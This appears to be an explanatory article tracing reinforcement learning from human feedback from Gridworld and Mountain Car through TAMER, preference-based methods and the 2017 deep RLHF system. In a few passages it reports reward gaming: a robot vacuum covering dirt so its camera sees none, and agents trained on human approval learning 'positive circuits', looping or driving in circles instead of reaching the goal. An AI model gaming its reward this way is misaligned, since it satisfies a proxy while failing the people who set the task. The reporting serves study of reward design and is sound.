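# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from Gridworld and Mountain Car to language models

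## Background: how text generation becomes a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule that gives a numerical reward, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. A reader can pick the better of two summaries of a news article without being able to put the standard into code, and RLHF uses such judgements for training. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), a person defines the objective in RLHF and keeps refining it during training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning fixes it in advance.

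Researchers developed the method on small problems, such as a grid of cells or a toy car in a valley, before applying it to video games and simulated robots in 2017 and to language models from 2019. The vocabulary comes from these small problems and is easiest to learn through them.

### A grid of thirty cells

A simple Gridworld has five rows and six columns, with a goal in the top right-hand corner. The learner, or *agent*, is a program that moves a marker from cell to cell. The *state* is the marker's current cell, and an *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *transition* is the rule that determines the next state. For example, a move right from column four leads to column five, and a move into the outer wall leaves the marker where it was. In other grids the marker sometimes slips, so the transition gives a probability for each possible next cell. Entering the goal brings a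 reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other move brings 0. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

Such an arrangement is called a Markov decision process. Kaufmann and colleagues define it by its states, actions, transition function, reward function, distribution over starting states and discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The grid meets this condition because the marker's route to a cell doesn't affect where it can go from there.

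A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, we need to measure how well a trajectory went, usually by its *return*, which is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1 at the goal, reaching the goal on the third move gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81 and reaching it on the fifth gives 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so the agent does better by taking the shorter route. With γ = 1, both routes have the same return of 1.

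The *value* of a state is the average return a given policy earns from that state. Suppose the policy goes right until it reaches the edge and then up, except in the cell at row two, column four, where it chooses right or down with equal probability. Going right from that cell reaches the goal on the third move, for a return of 0.81, and going down reaches it on the fifth, for a return of 0.656. The value of the cell is the average of the two, 0.733. The *advantage* of an action is the average return it leads to minus the value of the state, which here is +0.077 for going right and −0.077 for going down. Advantages rank the actions available in a state, and most of the methods that later trained language models use them.

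### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a harder problem. Andrew Moore introduced it in his 1990 doctoral thesis at Cambridge, and a widely used version is the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, part of an open-source collection of test environments. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. The state consists of the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07. The three actions are accelerating left, accelerating right, and doing neither.

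At each step the engine adds 0.001 to the velocity, subtracts 0.001, or leaves it unchanged. Gravity then subtracts 0.0025 × cos(3 × position), and the car moves at the new velocity. At position 0, partway up the right-hand slope, gravity subtracts the full 0.0025 while the engine can add only 0.001, so a car at rest there rolls backwards even at full throttle. To reach the goal, the agent must first move away from it, reversing up the left-hand slope to build speed on the way down.

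The reward is −1 for every step until the car passes position 0.5, and the environment cuts an episode off after 200 steps. Every failed run therefore has an undiscounted return of −200, whether the car almost reached that position or never left the valley floor.

Position and velocity vary continuously, so no table can hold a row for every state. Programmers can divide each range into intervals and give each combination of intervals one row. Or they can use *function approximation*, which replaces the table with a function that has adjustable weights. The function takes position and velocity as input and outputs an estimate of value or a probability for each action. What the agent learns at one position then carries over to nearby positions.

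### Text as states and actions

A pretrained language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of all three together is 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes pretraining as adjusting the network's weights to make the texts in a very large collection as probable as possible. To generate text, a program draws one token from the network's probabilities, appends it, feeds the longer text back in and draws again. Because pretraining optimizes only for how likely a text is, not for whether it is true or useful, the model can write fluently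 and still give a poor answer.

There are two ways to describe text generation in terms of states and actions, as with the grid, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) presents both. In the *token-level view*, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. In the *response-level view*, the state is the prompt alone and the action is the entire response, so the episode ends after one action. This second kind of problem is called a contextual bandit, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect which situation comes next.

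In the token-level view, the transition is deterministic and known in advance because each action simply appends the chosen token to the state. Mountain Car is also deterministic, but its agent usually has to learn how the car responds by driving it. The Markov condition holds almost by definition in text generation, because the state contains the whole history. The episode ends when the model samples an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit.

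A pretrained language model is already a reinforcement learning policy and needs no conversion. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each transition. For text, every transition probability is 1, so the product reduces to the probability of the prompt times the token probabilities that a language model already computes.

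Lambert says that RLHF has no state transitions in the response-level view, because prompts come from a dataset and a response does not determine the next prompt. In conversations of several turns, a response does affect the next prompt, and he allows that one can model these conversations as longer episodes.

He also notes that implementations usually set the discount factor γ to 1. If γ were 0.99 instead, a reward at the end of a 500-token response would count for less than 1% of its full value when discounted back to the first token, and a policy earning positive scores could gain by stopping early. Brown and colleagues show that without discounting, the two views are equivalent and a response has the same total return in both. This remains true when the objective includes a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the expected penalty for a response is the sum of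 the expected penalties for its tokens.

### How large the problem becomes

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Generating 24 tokens, roughly one sentence, means choosing from that list 24 times, so a single prompt has 50,257²⁴, or about 7 × 10¹¹², possible continuations of that length. By comparison, the grid has 30 × 4 = 120 combinations of state and action.

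| Problem | States | Actions in each state | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 30 cells | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Mountain Car, each range cut into 100 slices | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 |
| 24 tokens after one prompt, token-level view | about 1.3 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 50,257 | about 7 × 10¹¹² |
| 24 tokens after one prompt, response-level view | 1 | about 7 × 10¹¹² | about 7 × 10¹¹² |

Changing the view moves the size from one column to another and does nothing to reduce it.

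The classical method for the grid is dynamic programming. A program keeps a table with one number for each of the 120 pairs and repeatedly recomputes every entry from the entries of the cell that the move leads to, until the numbers stop changing. This also works for Mountain Car if the ranges of position and velocity are divided into intervals. The table for text would be too large to fill in. A machine that had filled in 10¹⁸ entries a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10³⁵ by now. Averaging the returns observed in each state instead of recomputing the table would not help either, because the same partial response seldom appears twice.

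Methods that pass reward back one step at a time are also poorly suited to this setting. Brown and colleagues reject them because the quality score arrives only at the last token, and instead use an estimate that carries the score back over many steps at once.

The remaining option is to sample and approximate. A program can generate a few responses to each prompt, obtain scores for those and ignore all other possible responses. A neural network can replace the table, so that an adjustment made on one prompt also changes the probabilities on prompts that never came up in training. Learning from so few samples works only because of this effect on other prompts, although the effect is not guaranteed to be an improvement.

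Sampling from an untrained policy would still be hopeless. An agent on the grid can begin with random moves because a random walk through 30 cells will reach the goal before long. Random draws from 50,257 tokens produce gibberish, and the samples would hardly differ in score. Brown and colleagues judged that reinforcement learning on natural-language tasks would be "completely infeasible" without a pretrained policy. Suppose that pretraining narrows the choice to about ten plausible tokens at each step. There would still be 10²⁴ continuations, far too many to list, but most of them would be readable, and a person could judge them.

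### Where the reward comes from

Appending a token has no built-in reward. In Mountain Car, a line of code can check whether the car has passed the flag, but no such check exists for most writing, so the reward has to come from outside the generation process. In some early experiments, people supplied numerical rewards by pressing buttons as they watched an agent move. The approach used for language models mostly asks people for comparisons instead. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the formal setting as a decision process without a reward function, in which the learner can query a person, most often by asking which of two trajectories is better.

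Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The record contains only the prompt, the two responses, and which one the person preferred.

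To get from such records to a number, practitioners generally use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a preference depends on the two scores in this way:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the exponential is exp(−1) = 0.368 and the probability is 1/1.368, or 73%. A lead of two points gives 88%, and three give 95%. A *reward model* is a network that produces these scores, and training adjusts its weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If A leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and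 1.31, about four times as much, if the person chose B.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. Since the two responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, the added constant can even differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 3 on a request for a poem and a score of 1 on a tax question therefore do not show that the poem was the better response. The size of a gap does have meaning within the model, because doubling all the scores would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one.

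The lack of a fixed zero point for rewards does little harm when the reward model scores whole responses, as long as training uses only how a score compares with other scores on the same prompt. It can do harm when the model scores single steps. If people compare Mountain Car clips of equal length, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes none of the predicted preferences. But it turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, so the best policy is to stay in the valley as long as possible.

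The formula also assumes that people's preferences combine in a fixed way. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time, but real judgements may not follow this pattern. A single score cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. If half the raters strongly favour A and half strongly favour B, the fitted difference is zero, as it would be if no rater had a preference. Liu and colleagues treat this variation among raters as one of the basic statistical problems of RLHF. The Bradley-Terry model is still the usual choice, perhaps because it turns yes-or-no answers into scores that existing reinforcement learning methods can use.

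### The basic policy gradient

The method that suits this situation best, and from which most later training methods for language models descend, is the *policy gradient*. The policy is a network with weights θ. The program lets it act, observes whether each action turned out better or worse than expected in that state, and shifts the weights so that the better actions become more probable and the worse ones less. If J(θ) is the average return without discounting, the direction in which to shift the weights is

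∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, A is the advantage of that action, and E is the average over trajectories that the policy produces. The gradient of the logarithm points towards weights that make the action more likely. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the action's probability, which keeps the update from favoring actions merely because the policy samples them more often.

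The formula contains no derivative of the reward or the transition. It uses the reward only as a number, so the procedure is the same whether the reward comes from reaching the flag in Mountain Car or from a model of human preferences.

The coin-tossing cell in the grid shows what the advantage contributes. Suppose the policy has one adjustable preference for each of the two moves there, and we update them with a step size of 1. If the agent goes right, the advantage of +0.077 raises the probability of going right from 50% to 51.9%. If it goes down, the advantage of −0.077 lowers the probability of going down, so the probability of going right again rises to 51.9%. If we use the raw returns instead, both are positive, so whichever move the agent tries becomes more likely. The probability of going right rises to 69% if the agent goes right and falls to 34% if it goes down. The average update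 over many tosses is the same as with advantages, but individual updates vary far more, so the agent needs more samples to learn.

Subtracting this baseline does not change the average gradient, because the baseline does not depend on the action. The subtraction also helps because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. If a reward model adds a constant to the score of every response to a prompt, the expected score for that prompt includes the same constant, so the subtraction removes it.

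For text, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts the expected score for that prompt. In the response-level view, this difference, the advantage, multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the whole response. That log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so the token-level view gives the same update if every token receives the same advantage. In that case, the update for a response that scores higher than expected makes all its tokens more likely, including those in any mistaken steps. Giving tokens different advantages requires an estimate of how much each one contributed to the score, and whether that estimate is worthwhile has been disputed since 2024.

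## 2008–2015: Human trainers in Gridworld and Mountain Car

One way to find out how much each action contributed is to ask a person who is watching. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, built a system on this idea in 2008 called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of its recent behaviour and another to disapprove. The agent learns only from these key presses, not from the environment's reward.

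Some earlier systems had combined the trainer's signal with a programmed reward. In Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal's virtual kitchen, the agent learned from the sum of the two. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, kept the two signals separate because they considered them different kinds of information. In Mountain Car, the programmed reward is the same for reversing up the left-hand slope as for sitting in the valley, whereas a person can approve of reversing as soon as it happens. The trainer has already taken the long-term effects into account, so the agent does not have to work them out.

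### How TAMER learns from key presses

TAMER trains a model, Ĥ(s, a), to predict the trainer's signal for action a in state s. For Mountain Car the model is linear, meaning that its prediction is a weighted sum of features. The features are bumps spread over the plane of positions and velocities. Each is highest at its centre and fades with distance, so approval in one state also raises the prediction in nearby states.

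At every time step the program does three things:

1. It reads the trainer's signal h since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it subtracts the model's prediction from h and shifts the weights to reduce this error.
3. It computes Ĥ for each action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

When the trainer presses no key, the program does not update the model, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped giving feedback.

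Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for accelerating left in some state and 0.2 for accelerating right. The agent accelerates left and the trainer disapproves, which counts as −1, so the error is −1.3. With a step size of 0.1 and a single active feature of value 1, the prediction for accelerating left falls by 0.13, from 0.3 to 0.17. The next time the car is in that state, it accelerates right.

Most reinforcement learning programs explore by trying random actions now and then, but Knox and Stone found that always taking the action with the highest predicted approval was enough exploration in their tasks, since disapproval eventually pushes a bad action below an untried one. The method would fail if the trainer didn't know about the best action. The agent behaves as the trainer wants if the model ranks the actions in each state as the trainer would, even if its predictions don't match the strength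 of the trainer's approval.

### Spreading credit over recent actions

In the Mountain Car experiments the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Nobody can see a movement, judge it and press a key in less than about 0.2 seconds, so by the time a signal arrives the car has already done something else. TAMER treats the delay as random. It assumes that a key press refers to a single time step and gives each recent step a credit equal to the probability that it was the one:

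credit of a step = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the time the step lasted

Here x is the number of seconds before the key press, and f is the probability density of the trainer's delay. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the credits are as follows.

| Step took place (seconds before the press) | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 window | Credit |
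|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The program multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds the results and treats the sum as the input that earned the signal. Some of the approval therefore goes to steps the trainer did not mean to reward. Knox and Stone expected this to do little harm, since the credit stays within a few neighbouring steps.

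The width of the window is still guesswork. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) compares windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on a navigation task and reports success rates of 69%, 71% and 76%. The standard deviations are above 40 percentage points, so the comparison does not show which window is best.

### Trainers against autonomous agents

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. They knew the goal of the task but nothing about the learning algorithm, and four of them had no background in computer science. Each person trained three agents, with 20 episodes per agent, and the first agent counted as practice. For comparison, Knox and Stone used Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state from the programmed reward. They tuned one Sarsa agent to collect the most reward over its first 3 episodes and another over its first 20.

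On average, the human-trained agents reached the goal faster than the 3-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They also beat the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes, after which the two were about level. Agents trained by the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent. The four trainers without a computing background did at least as well as the other fifteen. Comparing by episodes favors Sarsa in one respect, because it leaves out the fifty or more rounds of tuning that each Sarsa agent needed.

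The difference was larger in Tetris, where players rotate and place falling blocks to complete horizontal lines. Each action was the final placement of a block, and the agent made less than one placement per second. Trainers could therefore judge each placement, and the program didn't need to divide their feedback among several actions. Nine people trained agents after two practice runs. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. A comparable method that learned from the game score cleared about 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games.

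Other programs eventually played far better. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidate players, reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, although it had learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. Knox and Stone concluded that human training produces a good policy quickly, but that well-tuned autonomous agents eventually play better.

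A year later Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, called human feedback "rich yet flawed" and programmed reward "poor yet flawless", and tried to combine their strengths. They took two of the nineteen Mountain Car reward models, a middling one and the best one, and tested eight ways of combining each with Sarsa over 500 episodes. The most effective method added the model's prediction to Sarsa's own estimate only when Sarsa chose an action, and shrank the prediction's weight by 2% after every episode. After 100 episodes the prediction had 13% of its original weight, so the trainer guided early play and the programmed reward determined later play. As long as Sarsa started with low value estimates, this method beat both Sarsa alone and the reward model alone, in final performance and in total reward.

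One of the less successful combinations used the trainer's feedback only to rate states, regardless of the action, and it made little difference. Knox and Stone suggested that the feedback mostly shows which action is better in a given state and gives little information about which states are better. This is close to the definition of an advantage, and later researchers took up the idea. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes an algorithm called COACH that treats each human signal as an estimate of the advantage. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers showed in 2017 that people's feedback, unlike an ordinary reward, depends on the agent's current policy. A trainer may praise a move by a beginner and ignore the same move by an agent that usually does better.

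### Positive circuits

A TAMER agent considers only the approval it expects for its next action, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. This makes learning easy but leaves the trainer to manage every move. An agent that added up future approval could in principle learn where the goal is and find its own way there. Knox and Stone studied such agents, which treat human approval as ordinary reward, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012).

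People praise agents more than they punish them. Of 46 people who had trained Tetris or Mountain Car agents in earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive feedback. This is a problem because if a sequence of moves leads back to where it began and earns more praise than blame along the way, an agent can repeat it forever. Knox and Stone call such a sequence a *positive circuit*.

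Consider an agent three moves from a goal that ends the episode. The trainer gives +1 for every move towards the goal and −0.5 for every move away from it, which seems a sensible way to teach. An agent that goes straight to the goal collects +1 three times. An agent that steps forward and back without end collects +1, −0.5, +1, −0.5 and so on. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the two are worth

finishing: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97

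looping: (1 − 0.5 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) = 25.4

With γ = 0.99, the agent earns much more by never reaching the goal. With γ = 0.5, finishing is worth 1.75 and looping only 1.0, so the agent goes to the goal. The problem starts well below 0.99. For an agent one move from the goal, finishing is worth 1 and turning back is worth (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²), which is greater than 1 once γ exceeds about 0.82. A larger reward at the goal would help at 0.99, but with γ = 1 the loop is worth an infinite amount, so no finite reward would make finishing worth more.

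Knox and Stone first tested this on the nineteen Mountain Car reward models, which had all produced reasonable driving at γ = 0. They trained a reinforcement learning agent on each model for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. At γ = 1, all nineteen agents ended up with the worst possible score, never reaching the flag, as did eighteen at γ = 0.99. The agents collected more predicted approval as their driving got worse. Many drove well at first and got worse only with further training.

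These trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate approval, and they may have adapted their feedback to that. In a second experiment, people therefore trained agents at the discount factor being tested. Participants recruited online had to teach a small robot to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 cells, where walls forced a route of at least 19 moves. The robot moved every 0.8 seconds, and the session ended when it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose from 0 through 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 to 1. With 42 participants across the five settings, the differences between 0 and 0.9 and between 0 and 1 were statistically significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not.

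The grid is small enough to check each trainer's reward model for positive circuits, which are loops with a net positive reward. Of the 42 models, 35 (83%) contained at least one. Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, but half of all the trainers who gave mostly punishment created a positive circuit.

The cause is again that the reward has no zero point. States can't recur in text, because every token makes the text longer, but a positive reward for each token would still favour long responses.

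### Planning towards a goal that never ends the task

Making all feedback negative would remove the circuits, but the agent would then hurry towards any way of ending the episode, including a failure. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone changed the task instead. When the robot reaches the goal, the program moves it back to the start, and the agent treats this as one more step in an endless task. In the three-move example, going to the goal now earns +1 on every move forever, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 25.4 for stepping back and forth. Adding the same constant to every reward also no longer changes which behaviour is best, because the agent receives it on every step whatever it does.

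Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, learns a model of the trainer's feedback as TAMER does and uses it as the reward in value iteration, a form of dynamic programming. Every 20 milliseconds it goes through all 30 cells and resets the value of each to

V(s) = maxₐ [ Ĥ(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

where s′ is the cell that action a leads to. That allows about 40 passes over the grid between one move and the next, so the agent's plan keeps up with the trainer's latest feedback. The agent then takes the action for which the expression in brackets is largest.

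*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) gives the fullest account of the results. In the continuing task, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1 and fully succeeded most often at 0.99. This was the first time people had reliably trained an agent that gave real weight to distant rewards.

The far-sighted agents had also learned more than a single route. Knox and Stone started each agent that had mastered the task from ten different cells off the shortest path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the shortest path near the goal, 9 of the 19 found another way. None of the agents with discount factors below 0.9 did, because they had learned which moves to make without learning where the goal was. The first test is weaker evidence than the second, since the far-sighted agents may have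 visited more of the ten cells during training.

In another experiment, a pit was closer to the start than the goal was. VI-TAMER again did much better when the task was continuing than when reaching the pit or the goal ended the episode.

This solution depends on updating every state repeatedly, which is possible with 30 cells. Knox and Stone also tried a version that updated mainly the states within reach of the agent's current position, as programs must in larger problems. In the continuing task, these agents took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. All values started at zero and most feedback was positive, so the cells an agent had visited had higher values than the cells beyond them, and the agent stayed near its starting point. Knox and Stone still recommended the short-sighted approach for practical applications.

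### What the trainers made possible

TAMER worked because a person could judge a single action, or at least a half-second of driving. It's easy to see that a car is reversing when it should be, or that a Tetris block has left a gap. Few tokens in a sentence can be judged this way, and a 500-token response would need 500 judgements. The trainer also had to keep watching and apply a consistent standard. Knox and Stone suspected that people expect more as an agent improves, so the same behaviour earns less approval later in a session. *Pref-GUIDE* handles this drift by converting live scores into comparisons between moments close together in time, so the standard has to hold only briefly. Researchers were by then also asking people to rank whole trajectories.

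The features were the second source of help. Knox and Stone chose them by hand for each task, so the model only had to learn weights for quantities that already described the situation well. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced these features with a neural network that took in screen images from the Atari game Bowling. A few hundred key presses were unlikely to be enough to teach the network to interpret images, so the researchers first trained its image-processing layers, without human feedback, to compress and reconstruct screens from random play. They also reused stored feedback and widened the credit window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agents often outscored their own trainers. Language models that learn from human feedback are also trained first on plentiful unlabelled data, because human judgements are scarce.

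Learning also had to be fast enough for a human trainer to sit through. At 150 milliseconds a step, twenty Mountain Car episodes of 150 steps take seven and a half minutes. The 4,000 episodes of the discounting experiment, at 400 steps each, would take 67 hours at that speed. Only a stored model of the trainer can give feedback for that long, and the agents learned to drive in circles during those long runs.

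### Written feedback in a Gridworld

A language model can now do some of what the credit window did. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, had 26 people teach an agent to follow a particular path through a grid of 5 by 10 cells. Only the participants could see the path. Pictures of household objects served as landmarks. After each attempt of ten steps, a participant wrote a comment. One person approved of the first two steps and told the agent to "go above the clock and then through the toilet". GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, received the comment, the agent's route and the positions of the landmarks, and returned a list of cells, each labeled 1 for good or 0 for bad.

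The program keeps a probability distribution over each cell's reward, with a starting mean of 0.5. One good label raises the mean to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.83, while a single bad label lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25. Dynamic programming then finds the ten-step route with the highest expected total reward. Unlike a key press in TAMER, a comment can refer to cells the agent has never entered.

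Each agent received four rounds of feedback. When participants had brief instructions on what to write, 25.5% of the agents ended up following the path exactly, close to the 25.0% for simulated agents that received the correct label for every cell they visited. None of the agents succeeded when participants chose the better of two routes, or when they only rated the attempt in words such as "horrible" or "amazing". Four choices between two routes can distinguish at most sixteen possibilities, so the failure of comparisons here is weak evidence of how they perform when people supply thousands of them.

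Without the instructions, no agent learned the whole path, and the average error was statistically indistinguishable from that of the agents trained on comparisons. People wrote comments such as "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which a model could not use without information about the path or the star. Even with instructions, only 70.6% of the labels were correct. On the same comments, the older GPT-3.5 led to success in 9.8% of cases and a newer reasoning model in 31.4%. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues still had to write a separate prompt for each environment, much as Knox and Stone had to choose features for each task.

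## 2011–2017: Comparisons of behaviour, from Mountain Car to Atari

A TAMER trainer had to apply the same standard of approval for a whole session. Picking the better of two attempts requires no fixed standard, and from 2011 researchers built learning methods on such comparisons. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, RLHF in its modern form began that year, when two groups independently introduced it under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. The term RLHF appeared about ten years later.

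### Why comparisons instead of scores

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give four reasons why numerical rewards are hard to write:

- An agent may collect the reward without doing the task. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera sees no dirt can cover the dirt up.
- The reward often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and the two purposes can conflict.
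- Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a simulated cancer treatment, call for an infinite penalty. Standard algorithms can't handle one, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite number.
- If a task has several objectives, somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

With comparisons, nobody has to choose these numbers. A comparison contains less information than a pair of ratings, which also show how far apart the two attempts are. But Wirth and colleagues consider it unclear whether people can convey that extra information reliably.

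Researchers could also have used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out a reward function from demonstrations, but it needs an expert who can perform the task. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, were interested in swarms of small robots, where a person can't easily take the place of one robot and usually doesn't know what each robot should do. The person can still see which of two runs went better. Because a human had to rank the runs, Akrour and colleagues wanted a method that needed between a few dozen and a couple of hundred judgements.

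### APRIL on Mountain Car

A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reduced the number of judgements further with *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning) by having the program choose what to show the expert. The agent performs one trajectory, the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the program uses the answer to choose the next policy to try.

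APRIL describes each trajectory with few numbers and without hand-made features. It groups similar readings from the agent's sensors and motors into clusters, then calculates the share of time the trajectory spends in each cluster. Suppose Mountain Car had just three clusters, for the valley floor, the left-hand slope and the right-hand slope. A car that hardly moves might have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a car that rocks back and forth might have 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. This description leaves out the order of events.

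The program then gives each cluster a weight. The *utility* of a trajectory is the sum of its shares, each multiplied by its cluster's weight. The program chooses the smallest weights that make the utility of every preferred trajectory at least 1 higher than that of the trajectory it was compared with, with a penalty for any shortfall. If the expert prefers the rocking car, the weights are −1.67 for the valley floor and 0.83 for each slope. The utilities are −1.17 for the car that hardly moves and −0.17 for the one that rocks.

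These weights give no credit for reaching a cluster that no trajectory has visited yet. An agent that simply maximized the fitted utility would therefore have little reason to try anything new. APRIL instead considers all the weightings w that agree with the expert's answers so far, and scores a new trajectory u against the current best trajectory b by its *expected utility of selection*:

EUS(u) = E[ max( utility of u under w, utility of b under w ) ]

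Suppose two weightings are equally likely, and the current best trajectory is worth 0.5 under both. One new trajectory is worth 0.55 under both, so its score is 0.55. A second is worth 0.9 under one weighting and 0.1 under the other. Its average is only 0.5, but the agent can keep the old trajectory if the new one turns out to be worse, so its score is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7. The program therefore shows the expert the second trajectory.

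APRIL fits the weights twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new trajectory and once as if the expert had preferred the old one, because averaging over every possible weighting would take too long. It then gives more influence to whichever preference fits the earlier rankings more easily.

In the Mountain Car experiment, the policy was a small neural network with 37 weights, and a program took the expert's place. The program preferred the trajectory that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer to the top at any point in 1,000 steps. Unlike the usual reward, this rule can rank two failed trajectories. After 15 rankings, APRIL did about as well as inverse reinforcement learning, averaged over 101 runs. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only 7 iterations, but it began with an expert's demonstration, while APRIL received one yes-or-no answer per trajectory.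 The simulated expert never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how many rankings a person would need to give.

### Shorter clips

To rank whole trajectories, a person has to watch them. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed comparing short clips instead. Both clips start from the same state, and in Mountain Car each lasted ten steps. The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip closer to what that policy would have done. It keeps a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after each answer. The answers again came from a program, which knew a good policy and sometimes made random errors.

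On Mountain Car, the method needed more than 500 random comparisons to match its performance with 50 chosen for how much they would change its estimates. Many random policies drive the car in nearly the same way, so the two behaviours in a random pair were hard to tell apart, and later comparisons repeated earlier ones. The choice of comparisons made little difference in two other tasks, swinging up a two-link robot and balancing a bicycle.

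### The 2017 system

Both methods relied on small policies and simple models of what the expert wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced these with neural networks. They trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and agents that played Atari games from screen images. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. As in TAMER, a learned model therefore provides most of the feedback in place of a person, but here the agent maximizes the sum of predicted rewards over time instead of the predicted approval for its next action.

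Three processes run at once, and none waits for the others to finish:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a policy-gradient algorithm updates it to earn more reward from the reward model.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, or in Atari on the latest 3,000, and passes its updated weights to the first process.

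The clips lasted one to two seconds and did not need to start from the same state. Before judging a game, raters played it for five minutes. The instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Raters took three to five seconds to answer.

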